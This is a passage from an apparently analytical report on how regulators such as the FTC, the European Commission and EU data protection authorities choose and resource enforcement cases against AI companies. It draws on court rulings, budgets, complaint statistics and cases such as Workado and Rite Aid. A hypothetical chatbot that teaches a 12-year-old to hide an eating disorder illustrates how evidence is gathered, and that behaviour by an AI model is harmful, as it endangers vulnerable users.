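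The EU's highest court considered how far this duty goes in the *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen*, which the Council of the European Union circulated in 2024. An employee of a German savings bank had looked up a customer's data several times without permission. The bank reported this to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse but not to the customer, who found out by chance and complained. By then the bank had disciplined the employee, who had confirmed in writing that she had not copied or passed on the data. The commissioner asked the bank to keep its access logs longer and took no further action.

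The customer sued the authority to make it fine the bank. He argued that once an authority has established a breach, it must take some corrective measure, though it can choose which. The court held that a complainant has no right to a fine and that an authority may exceptionally take no corrective measure, for instance because the company had suitable safeguards, ended the breach as soon as it learned of it and made sure it would not recur. But an authority must use its corrective powers, which range from a reprimand to a fine or a ban on processing, whenever this is appropriate, necessary and proportionate. The court left it to the German judges to decide whether the authority had stayed within these limits.

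Suppose a chatbot falsely tells users that a named man has been convicted of fraud. If he lives in Germany, he can require an authority to investigate and to defend its decision in court. The FTC would not have to do either if he complained to it from Ohio. The *Land Hessen* exception might help a developer that quickly and permanently stops the false statement, but it would help much less if the model kept producing new versions, because the violation would then be continuing.

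The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. Mondaq's *TR v Land Hessen* notes that the ruling isn't binding there but may influence how the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, uses its powers. A British developer therefore can't rely on the ruling as law, though it has some reason to expect leniency if it fixes a problem promptly.

### The Commission's right to set priorities

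A drawback of requiring an authority to handle every complaint is that complainants gain some control over how it uses its time. The European Commission argued this about competition law in *Automec Srl v Commission of the European Communities* (1992), a case before the Court of First Instance. Automec had sold BMWs in Treviso, Italy, since 1960. BMW's Italian subsidiary let Automec's contract expire at the end of 1984, and Automec sued in Milan and lost. While its appeal was pending, it asked the Commission to order BMW to resume supplying it with cars and spare parts. The Commission closed the file without an investigation, partly because the Italian courts were already hearing the dispute and could rule on it.

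The Commission told the court that it had thousands of pending cases and few staff. It argued that if it had to investigate every complaint, the complaining companies would choose its cases according to their private interests. The court agreed that an authority with such a broad task must be able to set priorities. Since the Commission did not have to rule on whether BMW had broken the law, it did not have to look for evidence.

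Unlike the American justices, the European judges attached conditions. The Commission has to examine the facts and legal arguments in a complaint carefully and give specific reasons for rejecting it. It has to weigh the importance of the suspected violation for the common market against the chance of proving it and the size of the investigation required, rather than simply declare that the case is of too little interest to the European Community (now the EU). A court can then check those reasons for errors of fact or law, manifest misjudgment or misuse of power. A 2001 judgment published by BAILII confirmed that the Commission may reject low-priority complaints altogether as well as postpone them.

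These criteria may work against complaints about AI. A violation by a company that supplies models to half an industry could be very important for the common market, but it might also be hard to prove and require an extensive investigation. The Commission could then lawfully decline an important case because it lacks the staff or technical expertise to bring it.

### Who sets an agency's priorities

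The president picks the FTC's chair from among the commissioners. The chair manages the staff and so has a large say in which investigations get lawyers, but can't bring a case alone. The commissioners vote on whether to issue a complaint, and a tie blocks it. The agency has five seats, commissioners serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Lina Khan's resignation in early 2025 left two Republicans and two Democrats, so either party could have blocked a case.

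Agencies publish statements of priorities, but these are often too general to predict much. A report that the European Commission cited in *Automec* put cases of broad political significance first, then considered seriousness and urgency, and took the rest in chronological order. In its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities (2026)*, the FTC denies that it has much choice: "We don't get to pick and choose what laws we like". But an agency that enforces every statute still has to choose which violations to pursue, and in the same document the FTC withdraws a policy statement on face recognition and other biometric technology, partly because companies feared that the agency would find a disparate impact in their products.

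Congress can set an agency's priorities through the budget, sometimes by attaching conditions, or riders, that require the agency to spend money on one task or forbid it to spend any on another. The FTC must spend at least $10 million of its 2026 appropriation on enforcing the Take It Down Act, according to the FTC Office of Inspector General. That law requires online platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a request from a person shown in them without consent.

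Agencies now also take direction from presidential orders. The FTC says that it launched a review of anticompetitive regulations in response to one such order and that it seeks to advance the president's agenda. The White House budget office sends the agency complaints from the public about its rules and reviews its more significant regulatory proposals. Presidential policy also led the FTC to draft a policy on AI, retreat from disparate impact and cancel its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. Until recently, though, a commissioner could vote against the president's policy without losing her job.

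### *Trump v. Slaughter*

When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it allowed the president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*. In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them that keeping them on would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued over her removal.

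On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court upheld the firings in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it for him. The FTC exercises it by making binding rules, judging cases in-house and suing companies. Roberts placed the decision whether to sue at the core of executive power and cited an earlier ruling that the executive decides which violations to prioritize and how aggressively to pursue them. The decision puts an agency's choice of cases, which the Court had protected from the courts in *Heckler*, under the president's control.

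Justice Sotomayor objected in her dissent that presidents already had plenty of influence. They named the chair and shaped the budget, and the FTC's priorities had shifted under Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden. She thought the protection against removal limited that influence. Without it, a president can get around the limit on seats per party by firing every commissioner from the other party, and can use an agency to punish enemies and reward friends.

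Sotomayor's own account suggests that a new president would have changed the FTC's priorities with or without this ruling. The ruling makes the change faster and harder to resist. A president no longer has to wait for vacancies to get a majority, and can fire a commissioner, even one from his own party, over a single vote. Four months before the decision, the FTC's Office of Inspector General reported that the agency expected no effect on its daily work. This is unsurprising, because the agency was already operating without Slaughter and Bedoya.

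The ruling probably reaches well beyond the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the members of dozens of commissions now likely serve at the president's pleasure, although the Supreme Court protected the Federal Reserve's governors in a separate case the same day. Sotomayor listed the Consumer Product Safety Commission among the agencies likely to lose their independence. The effect on ordinary staff is less clear. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law scholar at Columbia University, says in the ABA Journal that the opinion makes no exception for civil service protections, though other precedents support them. If staff lost those protections too, a lawyer could be fired for investigating a company the White House likes.

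Congress could still respond, for example by taking powers back from the commissions or by requiring a supermajority vote, so that the president's party needs support from the minority. A supermajority rule might leave an agency unable to act, and it would do more to block new cases than to keep the agency from dropping existing ones, since an agency can neglect a violation without holding a vote. In the EU, by contrast, the GDPR forbids data protection authorities to take instructions from anyone, so a minister can't lawfully tell one to leave a developer alone.

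### Arguments for and against discretion

The best argument for discretion is that nobody has found a workable alternative. An agency that had to pursue every exaggerated claim about an AI product would have no time left for the dangerous ones. Officials also know things that a mechanical rule would leave out. Pollution inspectors in Gujarat, for example, achieved more when they chose which plants to inspect. This is a strong case for letting agencies choose, but a weaker one for letting them choose without giving reasons. The Commission has had to explain why it refuses cases since *Automec* and still sets priorities, although writing the explanations also takes staff time.

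Discretion also lets an agency respond to new products, such as cheap voice cloning, by reassigning investigators before the legislature passes a statute. It also lets an agency close a case without a sanction, as the commissioner in Hesse did, if the company has already dealt with the problem. Critics can answer that an agency can drop a subject as quickly as it took it up. Although new cases attract publicity, a decision to stop looking for them may never become public.

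Supporters also point out that a badly chosen case can do lasting damage. The FTC's cases against Scott Tucker and Intuit both ended in rulings that made refunds harder to get. An agency has good reason to avoid testing a doubtful theory against a rich opponent. But bringing only safe cases helps the developers who would have lost the harder ones, because it leaves difficult questions about AI open, such as whether the FTC can make an unwilling company delete a model.

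The most obvious objection to broad discretion is that it allows unequal treatment. Two developers may make the same false claim about accuracy, and only one may spend three years in litigation. Some inequality is unavoidable unless the agency can pursue everyone, and suing one company may be enough to warn the other. The inequality is harder to defend if the agency picked its target for a bad reason. European complainants can ask a court to examine the agency's reasons, while Americans can do so only if their case falls under one of the narrow exceptions to *Heckler*.

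The majority in *Slaughter* had a serious reply to the dissent on political direction. Somebody has to set priorities, and Roberts argued that if a president controls them, voters know whom to blame. His argument works reasonably well for a public change of policy, such as the end of disparate impact claims, but badly for individual cases. FTC investigations are generally non-public, and voters can't punish a president for protecting a developer if they never learn that the agency was investigating it.

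Unpredictable enforcement is a problem for developers as well as the public, since an agency can change its priorities in less time than it takes to build and sell a model. Companies can protect themselves by complying with the law as written, whatever the current chair thinks of it. They have a financial reason to do so, because an agency's decision not to sue doesn't make the conduct legal. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, which is longer than a presidential term, so a new administration can pursue violations that the last one ignored. The FTC has only three years to seek refunds under Section 19, so the oldest claims can expire during four years of neglect.

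## What staff and budgets allow agencies to do

Even an agency that can choose its cases freely can bring only as many as it has the staff, money and time to investigate and litigate. The FTC's capacity has risen and fallen sharply within a few years. Through the 2010s the agency had between 1,100 and 1,160 full-time positions and roughly $300 million a year. Congress then raised its appropriation from $310 million in 2019 to $430 million in 2023, and the FTC hired about 175 more people.

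The reversal began in fiscal 2024, when Congress cut the FTC's appropriation by 1% and a presidential order gave federal employees a 5.2% raise without funding it. Expecting deeper cuts, the agency offered staff payments to leave. About 250 people left in fiscal 2025, nearly twice the usual number, according to the FTC Office of Inspector General. Between January and September 2025, the FTC hired three attorneys. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave it $383.6 million, about 10% less than the year before.

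The FTC has asked Congress to restore that funding. In its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*, submitted in April 2026, it requested $426.7 million and 1,183 positions, 583 in consumer protection and 600 in competition. Only 71 of those positions would be for work on privacy and identity protection, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service.

FTC staff enforce or administer more than 80 laws. In fiscal 2025 the agency filed 40 consumer protection complaints in federal court, issued nine new administrative complaints and brought 14 competition actions. It filed about one new consumer protection complaint for every 12 consumer protection positions in its budget request. Staff also checked whether some 1,700 companies and individuals were obeying earlier orders. They handled more than 3.7 million reports and inquiries from the public, so many that nearly all the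 reports would go without a case of their own even if the FTC brought ten times as many cases.

Congress has sometimes conceded that a statute gives an agency more work than it can handle. A 1991 banking law gave the FTC duties that it lacked both the resources and the expertise to perform well. Since 1992, Congress has barred the agency from spending money on some or all of those duties.

### How a fixed staff changes the choice of cases

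Suppose a data protection authority has 20 staff, who work a total of 30,000 hours a year. It receives 2,000 complaints a year and spends five hours on each, which leaves 20,000 hours for investigations. A case about a misleading privacy notice takes 1,000 hours, while a case about how a developer trained its model takes 10,000 because staff have to obtain internal records, hire experts and answer a large legal team. The authority can bring 20 notice cases a year, or one training case and ten notice cases.

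If complaints rise by 64%, as they did in Spain in 2025, and the staff stays the same, handling complaints takes 16,400 hours and leaves 13,600 for cases. The authority can then bring 13 notice cases, or one training case and three notice cases. Bringing the training case used to mean giving up half of its notice cases, and now it means giving up ten of 13. The authority's leaders may care about AI as much as before, but they have a much stronger reason not to pursue the developer.

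Cases about AI products can also be cheap to bring. The FTC alleged that Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing put the figure at 53%. The central evidence in such a case is an advertisement and a test result, while proving that a chatbot's design damaged teenagers' health would take far more evidence.

Even ordinary cases have become more expensive. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex that consumer protection cases used to be cheap but now all need experts, and that the agency has to store terabytes of data to prove seemingly simple ones. The FTC Office of Inspector General has listed expert-witness costs as a management challenge since 2018. The FTC now controls these costs better by requiring a budget for each case and using its own economists, but it still can't predict them well, partly because they depend on how many companies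 settle.

That dependence gives the agency a reason to settle. If 8,000 of the 10,000 hours in the training case are for the trial, settling beforehand frees enough time for eight notice cases. The developer's lawyers can work this out too and hold out for a smaller payment or a narrower order. A company worth hundreds of billions can also afford an expensive trial more easily than an authority with 20 people can. Limited capacity therefore lowers the likely sanction as well as the chance of a case.

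New duties draw on an agency's existing budget. The FTC must spend $10 million of its $383.6 million budget for 2026, or 2.6%, on the Take It Down Act. The agency has to build a secure system for reports about intimate images and hire people trained to deal with victims. It then plans to investigate platforms that ignore removal requests, which will take more lawyers. The law may increase legal exposure for developers of image generators, but other developers may benefit if it takes staff away from cases against them.

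### European authorities and the complaints they must answer

Unlike the FTC, European data protection authorities have to handle every complaint, so a rise in complaints leaves them less time for investigations. The figures below come from Spain's authority, the AEPD, the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and the Luxembourg CNPD's *Annual report 2025* (2026). The Dutch figures come from the law firm Linklaters, and those for two German states come from heise online's *State data protection officers report record complaints and data breaches*.

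| Authority | Received in 2025 | Increase over 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spain | 30,931 complaints | 64% |
| Ireland | 16,160 new cases, including requests for advice | 45% |
| Netherlands | More than 13,500 complaints and tips | More than 75% |
| Baden-Württemberg | 7,673 complaints | More than 90% |
| Hesse | 6,070 complaints | 58% |
| Luxembourg | 846 complaints | 40% |

Spain shows most clearly what happens when staffing doesn't keep up with complaints. According to the *Memoria Anual 2025* of the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), its budget was €21.2 million, about 5% more than in 2024. It had 255 posts, three more than the year before, of which 233 were filled. Its inspection department was authorized to add posts but couldn't create them because Spain had not passed a new national budget. The authority resolved 29% more complaints than in 2024, a record, but still about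 7,400 fewer than it received. Resolutions fell from 96% of incoming complaints to 76%, and the average investigation took 55% longer.

The AEPD says it has to set priorities and wants to concentrate on the cases that affect people most. It has revised its criteria for opening investigations so that inspectors spend less time on unproductive ones. In 2025, 62% of investigations led to formal proceedings, up from 53%. Inspectors may be choosing cases better, or they may be avoiding those that are hard to prove. Investigations have also become longer, which suggests that inspectors aren't just choosing easy cases.

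Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, also wants to look for risks itself, including those from AI, instead of waiting for complaints. So far it has had little time to do so, and it opened only 14 of its 32,063 new cases in 2025 on its own initiative. A developer whose misuse of personal data goes unnoticed therefore runs little risk of a Spanish investigation.

Ireland's authority had €29.1 million and ended the year with 295 staff. It concluded 11,734 cases, 12% more than in 2024 but about 4,400 fewer than it received. In Hesse, staff numbers have not changed for years. The state's commissioner, Alexander Roßnagel, said his office could hardly avoid setting priorities and taking longer over cases.

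### Whether AI tools are driving the rise

Several authorities attribute much of the increase in complaints to chatbots. The Irish authority's attaché in Brussels said the same of authorities across Europe, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026). Irish officials recognize such complaints because some people paste the chatbot's entire answer into the form, including their own question, according to the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026). heise online reports that chatbots often refer people to the authorities as a free point of contact.

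The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees only the EU's own institutions, received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 in 2024, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* (2026). The Supervisor linked the increase in complaints about companies, national authorities and international organizations to AI tools, and rejected most of those complaints as inadmissible. The people who sent them may well have followed a chatbot's bad advice about where to complain.

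Other evidence suggests that chatbots are not the only cause. The AEPD attributes the Spanish rise to wider use of personal data and greater public concern about privacy. Spanish complaints fell in 2024, when chatbots were already popular, before jumping in 2025. In Hesse, complaints about credit bureaus rose from 503 to 1,613, about half of the state's total increase. Something specific to credit records may have caused that, though people with bad credit scores may also have learned from chatbots where to complain.

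The FTC describes the number of fraud reports it receives as relatively static, even though Americans have the same chatbots. But an American who reports a scam has no right to a decision, so they have less reason to ask a chatbot for a long legal argument.

AI tools have therefore probably caused some of the increase, but nobody has shown how much. If they have made complaining permanently easier, the authorities can't expect the numbers to fall back. The Irish Examiner reports that Ireland was on course for more than 20,000 cases in 2026. AI may also help the authorities keep up. The AEPD has bought generative AI licenses for its staff and is testing tools that search and summarize documents. Faster reading would free time for investigations, but it wouldn't help much with the trial of a complicated case.

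### Whether a new law brings new staff

General laws might be weakly enforced against AI companies because AI is only one of the many industries they cover. A law written for AI, with its own enforcers, could avoid that problem. One test is the EU's AI Act, which makes the European Commission's AI Office responsible for general-purpose models and leaves most other AI systems to national authorities.

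Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025 and a goal of 140. Its staff far outnumber the FTC's 71 privacy positions, but the office also promotes AI research and use, so many of them don't enforce anything. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models wanted 200 people to implement the AI Act, including 100 in the AI safety unit. Slow recruitment procedures, pressure to balance nationalities and uncompetitive pay have made hiring harder.

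Member states were still deciding how to organize and staff their authorities. A German draft law proposed 100 posts. Elsewhere, the new duties fall partly on agencies already behind on existing work. The AEPD lists the AI Act among seven EU laws that add to its work, along with rules on political advertising, health data and platform workers. It says it has asked for more staff and money but has not received an adequate response. The EU has since postponed the act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which gives the authorities more time to hire.

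Experience with another recent EU law, the Digital Services Act, suggests that dedicated powers don't make investigations quick. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the act in December 2023 and issued its first decision two years later, with part of the investigation still unfinished. Legislatures can also grant broad powers to administrations that can't use them. Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026), in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, studied 409 laws and policies on online misinformation worldwide and found almost no correlation, about −0.03, between the breadth of the powers these measures confer and the effectiveness of the country's government.

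The AI Act has created enforcement jobs that would not otherwise exist, which is an advantage over relying on general law. But its enforcers still have to choose a few cases to pursue.

### Money or political will

Agencies have an interest in blaming their budgets for weak enforcement. A skeptic could argue that determined leaders will find the lawyers for a case they really want to bring, and that an agency without such leaders will waste whatever funding it gets.

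Large cases take years, so a year's settlements partly reflect the staff an agency used to have. The FTC secured its $2.5 billion Prime settlement with Amazon, a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, in the same fiscal year that some 250 people left the agency. But it had filed the case in June 2023, when its appropriation was at its peak, and staff did much of the investigation and preparation before the cuts. The effect of the departures on cases like this may not show until later in the decade.

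The Amazon settlement also shows that dollar totals are a poor measure of an agency's reach. In fiscal 2025, the FTC obtained orders for more than $1.8 billion in refunds and similar payments and more than $1 billion in civil penalties, and Amazon accounts for most of both. A shrinking agency can therefore report a record year while nearly every other company becomes less likely to face a case.

Comparing agencies of similar size should help to separate the effect of willingness to enforce from that of resources, but agencies' legal duties also differ. Spain's authority imposed 326 fines in 2025. Ireland's, with a somewhat larger staff and budget, concluded four large inquiries, one of which ended in a €530 million fine against TikTok. The difference is weak evidence that Ireland is less willing to act, because under the one-stop-shop rule it leads the cross-border cases against many of the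 largest technology companies, and those take much longer than a complaint about a Spanish shop. National totals are equally hard to interpret. According to figures in Captain Compliance's *Enforcement Trends in European Data Protection* (2026), Slovakia, with fewer than six million people, imposed 542 fines and France imposed 84, but the French fines were worth far more than most.

South Korea provides a better comparison because the country and the offense stay the same. Abbas and colleagues report about 16 arrests in 793 cases of sexual deepfakes over three years. In the first nine months of 2024 there were 812 reports, and police caught 387 suspects. Parliament tightened the law only in September of that year, so the new wording can hardly explain the change. Public attention had grown, and the police had set up a dedicated task force. Greater will to enforce the law mattered here because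 it led police to assign investigators to the problem. The figures don't separate the effect of the task force from that of better reports by the public.

The Spanish authority's new leaders wanted to look for violations proactively, but they had too few staff, and handling complaints left little time for it.

Leaders' priorities matter most when an agency's budget is fixed. The FTC told Congress that it was working on what it called censorship by technology companies, medical claims about gender dysphoria in children, and suspected advertising boycotts of media companies. It described the first two as expensive and time-consuming and expected extensive litigation over the boycott investigations. Lawyers working on these matters can't spend that time on a case about a chatbot. A different chair with the same 1,183 positions could assign them to investigate AI developers instead, which would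 greatly increase the developers' exposure to enforcement.

Over several years, the budget depends on political will. Ferguson told MLex that the administration's earlier request for only $383 million was a sign that Republicans disliked the direction the FTC had taken under its previous leaders. He read the larger request for 2027 as a sign of approval. Stigler described this kind of adjustment through the budget. If Ferguson is right, the effects of money and political will can't be fully separated.

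However, political leaders can cut an agency's capacity faster than they can rebuild it. The FTC took about three years to add 175 people and lost 250 in one year, though perhaps half of those would have left in an ordinary year. By February 2026 it had hired one more attorney and was hiring another 15, along with ten paralegals and seven statisticians. A president can reduce enforcement within a year, but a successor who wants to increase it has to wait for new lawyers to arrive, learn the work and build cases that may take years to reach a court.

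## What technical expertise a case against an AI company requires

Suppose a company advertises its chatbot app as "safe for children", and a mother complains to a consumer protection agency that the app taught her 12-year-old daughter how to hide an eating disorder. Even if the agency has the lawyers and money for a case and its leaders want to bring one, it still has to prove that the slogan was false or that the company had no good reason to believe it, and the product may have changed several times since the girl used it. Proving either takes technical expertise, meaning the ability to obtain, test and explain evidence about how an AI system works.

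### Proving that a chatbot is unsafe

Investigators first have to know what to ask for. A commercial chatbot is usually more than a language model. The company writes standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and it may run a second, smaller model that screens messages and blocks some of them. Investigators who have never heard of the screening model won't ask how often it misses a message about self-harm, or who decided how strict to make it. Investigators also need the tests the company ran before launch, its record of later changes, and any emails in which safety staff discussed the product's slogan with the marketing department.

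They then have to preserve the product as it was. The version the girl used in March may be gone by June, and even a small change to the standing instructions can alter the answers. The agency should tell the company to keep the model, instructions, screening software, settings and conversation logs for every version it sold while the slogan ran. Otherwise the agency can only test the current app, and the company can reply that it fixed the problem in May.

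A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so one bad conversation shows that harmful advice is possible but not how common it is. If investigators hold 2,000 conversations, writing as a 12-year-old would, and 12 of them produce harmful advice, the failure rate in the sample is 0.6%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between about 0.3% and 1%. If children have 100,000 conversations a day with the app, about 300 to 1,000 of them would then produce harmful advice.

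That estimate holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones. The company's expert will point out that the testers kept asking about dieting, while most children ask about homework. The investigators can partly answer this objection by taking their questions from the company's logs, but logs are hard to interpret. Many children will have lied about their age. A low number of blocked messages could mean that few children asked about self-harm or that the screening model missed their messages. Someone has to read a sample and decide which answers were harmful, and a second person should do the same to see whether they agree.

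In a case about an app's safety slogan, training data may matter less than one would expect, because the app's behavior is better evidence than the text its model was trained on. An agency that knows this can save months of work. If the charge were instead that the company had collected children's messages unlawfully, the agency would have to trace what went into the model.

Finally, the agency's expert has to defend these choices under cross-examination, against people who may have built the system and worked on it for years.

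### The advertiser's duty to hold evidence

The FTC can avoid much of this work because its substantiation doctrine requires an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. The doctrine goes back to a 1972 decision about a Pfizer sunburn remedy. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note on the decision, quotes the agency's warning that an unsupported claim would violate Section 5 whether or not it was true.

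The FTC explained why in a policy statement appended to a 1984 decision. An objective claim implies that the advertiser has support for it, and consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew the advertiser had none. An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have the tests. For other claims, the amount of evidence required depends on factors including the consequences of a false claim, the cost of gathering evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A false promise of safety could seriously harm a child, and a few thousand test conversations cost little, so the chatbot company should need a good deal of evidence.

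The FTC then has to show what the slogan conveyed to parents, what evidence the company had when the advertisement appeared, and why that evidence was inadequate. If the company had tested the app only with adults' questions, the FTC might win without running the chatbot or knowing anything about the model's internals. Testing the app afterwards would not cure the violation, but the FTC might drop the matter if the tests showed the claim was true, because it considers suing over such a claim often inappropriate.

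The FTC used this doctrine against Workado, an Arizona company that sold a detector of AI-written text for $49 a month. Workado advertised that the detector was 98.3% accurate and had been trained on material that included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had not built or trained the underlying model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

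The students also tested their model on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two, and published the results. Workado did no testing of its own. It took the accuracy figure for academic text, although it promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other plain prose.

The 53% that the FTC attributed to "independent testing" in April 2025 came from these students, who were independent of Workado but had built the model themselves. It also measures something different from the accuracy Workado advertised. The 98.3% was the share of all texts, human and AI-written, that the model classified correctly, while the 53.2% was the share of AI-written, non-academic texts that it identified as such. The model's best result for non-academic text on the measure Workado advertised was 74.5%.

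If half the test texts were human and both percentages came from the same test, 53.2% accuracy on AI texts and 74.5% accuracy overall imply that the detector classified about 96% of the human texts correctly. The head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That is fair if the user wants to know whether the detector will catch AI-written text, which is the comparison the complaint makes. But it is much too harsh if the user is a teacher afraid of accusing an honest student, because a coin toss would wrongly accuse half of the honest students.

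An expert for Workado could have used this to embarrass the agency at trial, but probably wouldn't have saved the company. An accuracy of 74.5% is still far below 98.3%, and Workado had no evidence that its figure applied to marketing copy. Because the doctrine didn't require the FTC to prove exactly how well the detector worked, the agency had some room for error.

Workado settled with the FTC, whose commissioners approved the order 3–0. The order requires no payment, but it bars the company from advertising the effectiveness of its AI detection products without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must also keep that evidence, notify customers and file compliance reports. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025). The evidence must also be timely, which CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC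 over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* takes to mean that Workado must test again whenever it repeats a claim, since detectors get worse as new models appear.

### Proving that a company never checked

A regulator cannot demand substantiation from a company that has made no claim. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in some of its stores without informing customers, and told employees not to reveal it. In a December 2023 complaint, the FTC (2023) therefore alleged that the practice was unfair. Its main allegation was that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable measures to prevent harm, such as testing the software before using it and monitoring its accuracy afterwards.

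Rite Aid used software to compare customers' faces on camera with photographs of suspected shoplifters and other "persons of interest". When two faces were similar enough, the software sent an alert to employees' phones. Employees then followed people around the store, told them to leave or called the police. They searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another case, they called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her to a photograph of someone employees described as a white woman with blonde hair.

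The FTC's staff showed that the software made thousands of mistakes by looking at where the alerts came from, without having to explain how it compared faces. In about seven months, the system produced more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the store that had supplied the photograph. One photograph set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores within five days. Another, taken in Los Angeles, produced more than 30 alerts in New York and Philadelphia, each within 24 hours of an alert in California. A juror can see that these can't all have been the same shoplifter without knowing anything about neural networks.

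Much of the remaining evidence came from Rite Aid's own documents. An internal presentation in favor of expanding the program listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". In its contract with Rite Aid, the first vendor disclaimed any responsibility for false identifications.

The FTC could not say how often the software was wrong, because employees had recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of the alerts. This gap was evidence for the FTC's allegation of failure to monitor, though it would have seriously weakened a case about a false accuracy claim. The agency did need some statistical skill for its allegations about race. Without reliable outcomes, it relied on the software's confidence scores. Matches with low scores were more often false, and low scores were significantly more likely in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group.

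The FTC's case against Rite Aid ended in a settlement, so no judge decided whether this evidence was enough. Rite Aid had to destroy the images and stop using face recognition on customers for five years, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Settlement with Rite Aid Mandates AI System Assessment*.

Rite Aid was a deployer, and the FTC did not name its two vendors as defendants. Instead, the agency used the first vendor's disclaimer as evidence against Rite Aid. If agencies mostly bring cases for failure to test, a developer that promises nothing may pass much of its legal exposure to the businesses that buy its software. The chatbot company in the example can't do this easily, because it sells directly to families and has promised that the product is safe.

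### Technologists inside the agencies

Before 2023 the FTC had very few engineers. Digiday's *As the FTC takes aim at tech giants* counted nine technologists just after the most senior of them, Erie Meyer, had left following a short stay. The agency created its Office of Technology in February 2023. According to PopSci's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*, the FTC planned to hire about 12 people, which would roughly double its number of technologists. The office's top priority was to help with investigations and lawsuits, and the FTC gave dissecting claims about AI products as an example.

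The office has since changed leaders at least twice. Jake Denton, a former researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, replaced its first head in February 2025, as PYMNTS's *FTC Appoints Jake Denton as Chief Technology Officer* (2025) reported. Around the same time, the agency dismissed about a dozen employees from four units, including the Office of Technology, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FTC removes around a dozen staff*. By December 2025 the office had an acting head, as the FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025) shows.

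It is unclear how many people work there now. The FTC's budget request for 2027 lists the office among those that support the agency's main bureaus but gives no headcount. It includes 38 consumer protection positions for "litigation technology and analysis", but that title could cover people who manage electronic documents as well as people who test software. Even if the office still had two dozen technologists, they would be only about 2% of the FTC's 1,014 employees in March 2026, according to the FTC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

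The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began hiring technologists in 2022. They worked on financial firms' chatbots and on whether borrowers received clear information about AI decisions on mortgages. On February 13, 2025, the administration dismissed up to 20 of them. Meyer, who had resigned as the bureau's chief technologist the week before, told Context that this was all or very nearly all of the team. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group, put the number at over 20.

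The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) could easily dismiss its technologists because it had hired them on temporary or fixed-term appointments, which normally last one to four years. American Banker's *Trump officials fire dozens of Chopra's hires at CFPB* reports that the bureau dismissed all employees on such appointments, including technologists. An agency that hires its engineers this way can lose most of its technical knowledge while its permanent lawyers stay.

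It is difficult to tell how much the loss of expertise itself reduced financial firms' exposure. The bureau issued multimillion-dollar orders against Block, Wise, and Apple and Goldman Sachs between 2022 and the dismissals, but this does not prove that the orders depended on the technologists. The administration was also halting most of the bureau's other work, so it could have left the same investigations unfinished even if the technologists had kept their jobs.

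The European Commission also has a dedicated unit, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in 2023 to help enforce the Digital Services Act. The centre already existed when the Commission began its case against X, but the first decision concerned matters largely visible from outside the company: the blue check marks X sold, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers who wanted public data. The Commission left for later the question of whether X did enough against illegal content and manipulation, which is much harder to establish.

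### How often expertise is decisive

The Workado case suggests that an agency can win an AI case with little technical work. A lawyer in the FTC's Northwest regional office led it, and the crucial test results were on a public website. Somebody had to recognize that Workado's product ran on a model trained for a different kind of text, but that took modest knowledge rather than a laboratory. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* reports that the agency also obtained $193,000 from DoNotPay, which had called its service a robot lawyer, and an order against making such claims without evidence.

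These companies were also easy opponents. A large developer that advertises a chatbot as safe for children will probably have thousands of test results to support the claim. The FTC would then have to dispute the quality of that evidence, which again means arguing about samples, versions and definitions of harm. The substantiation doctrine therefore helps the agency more against careless companies than against developers with large research staffs.

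An older privacy case, against the Atlanta medical laboratory LabMD, shows how technical evidence can be unreliable. A file-sharing program on one of LabMD's computers had exposed a file with data on about 9,300 people. Tiversa, a security company, found the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. When LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to get the file. A former Tiversa employee later testified that the company had fabricated evidence of the file spreading online. In 2015 the FTC's administrative law judge dismissed the case because the agency's lawyers had not proved that anyone was likely to suffer substantial harm.

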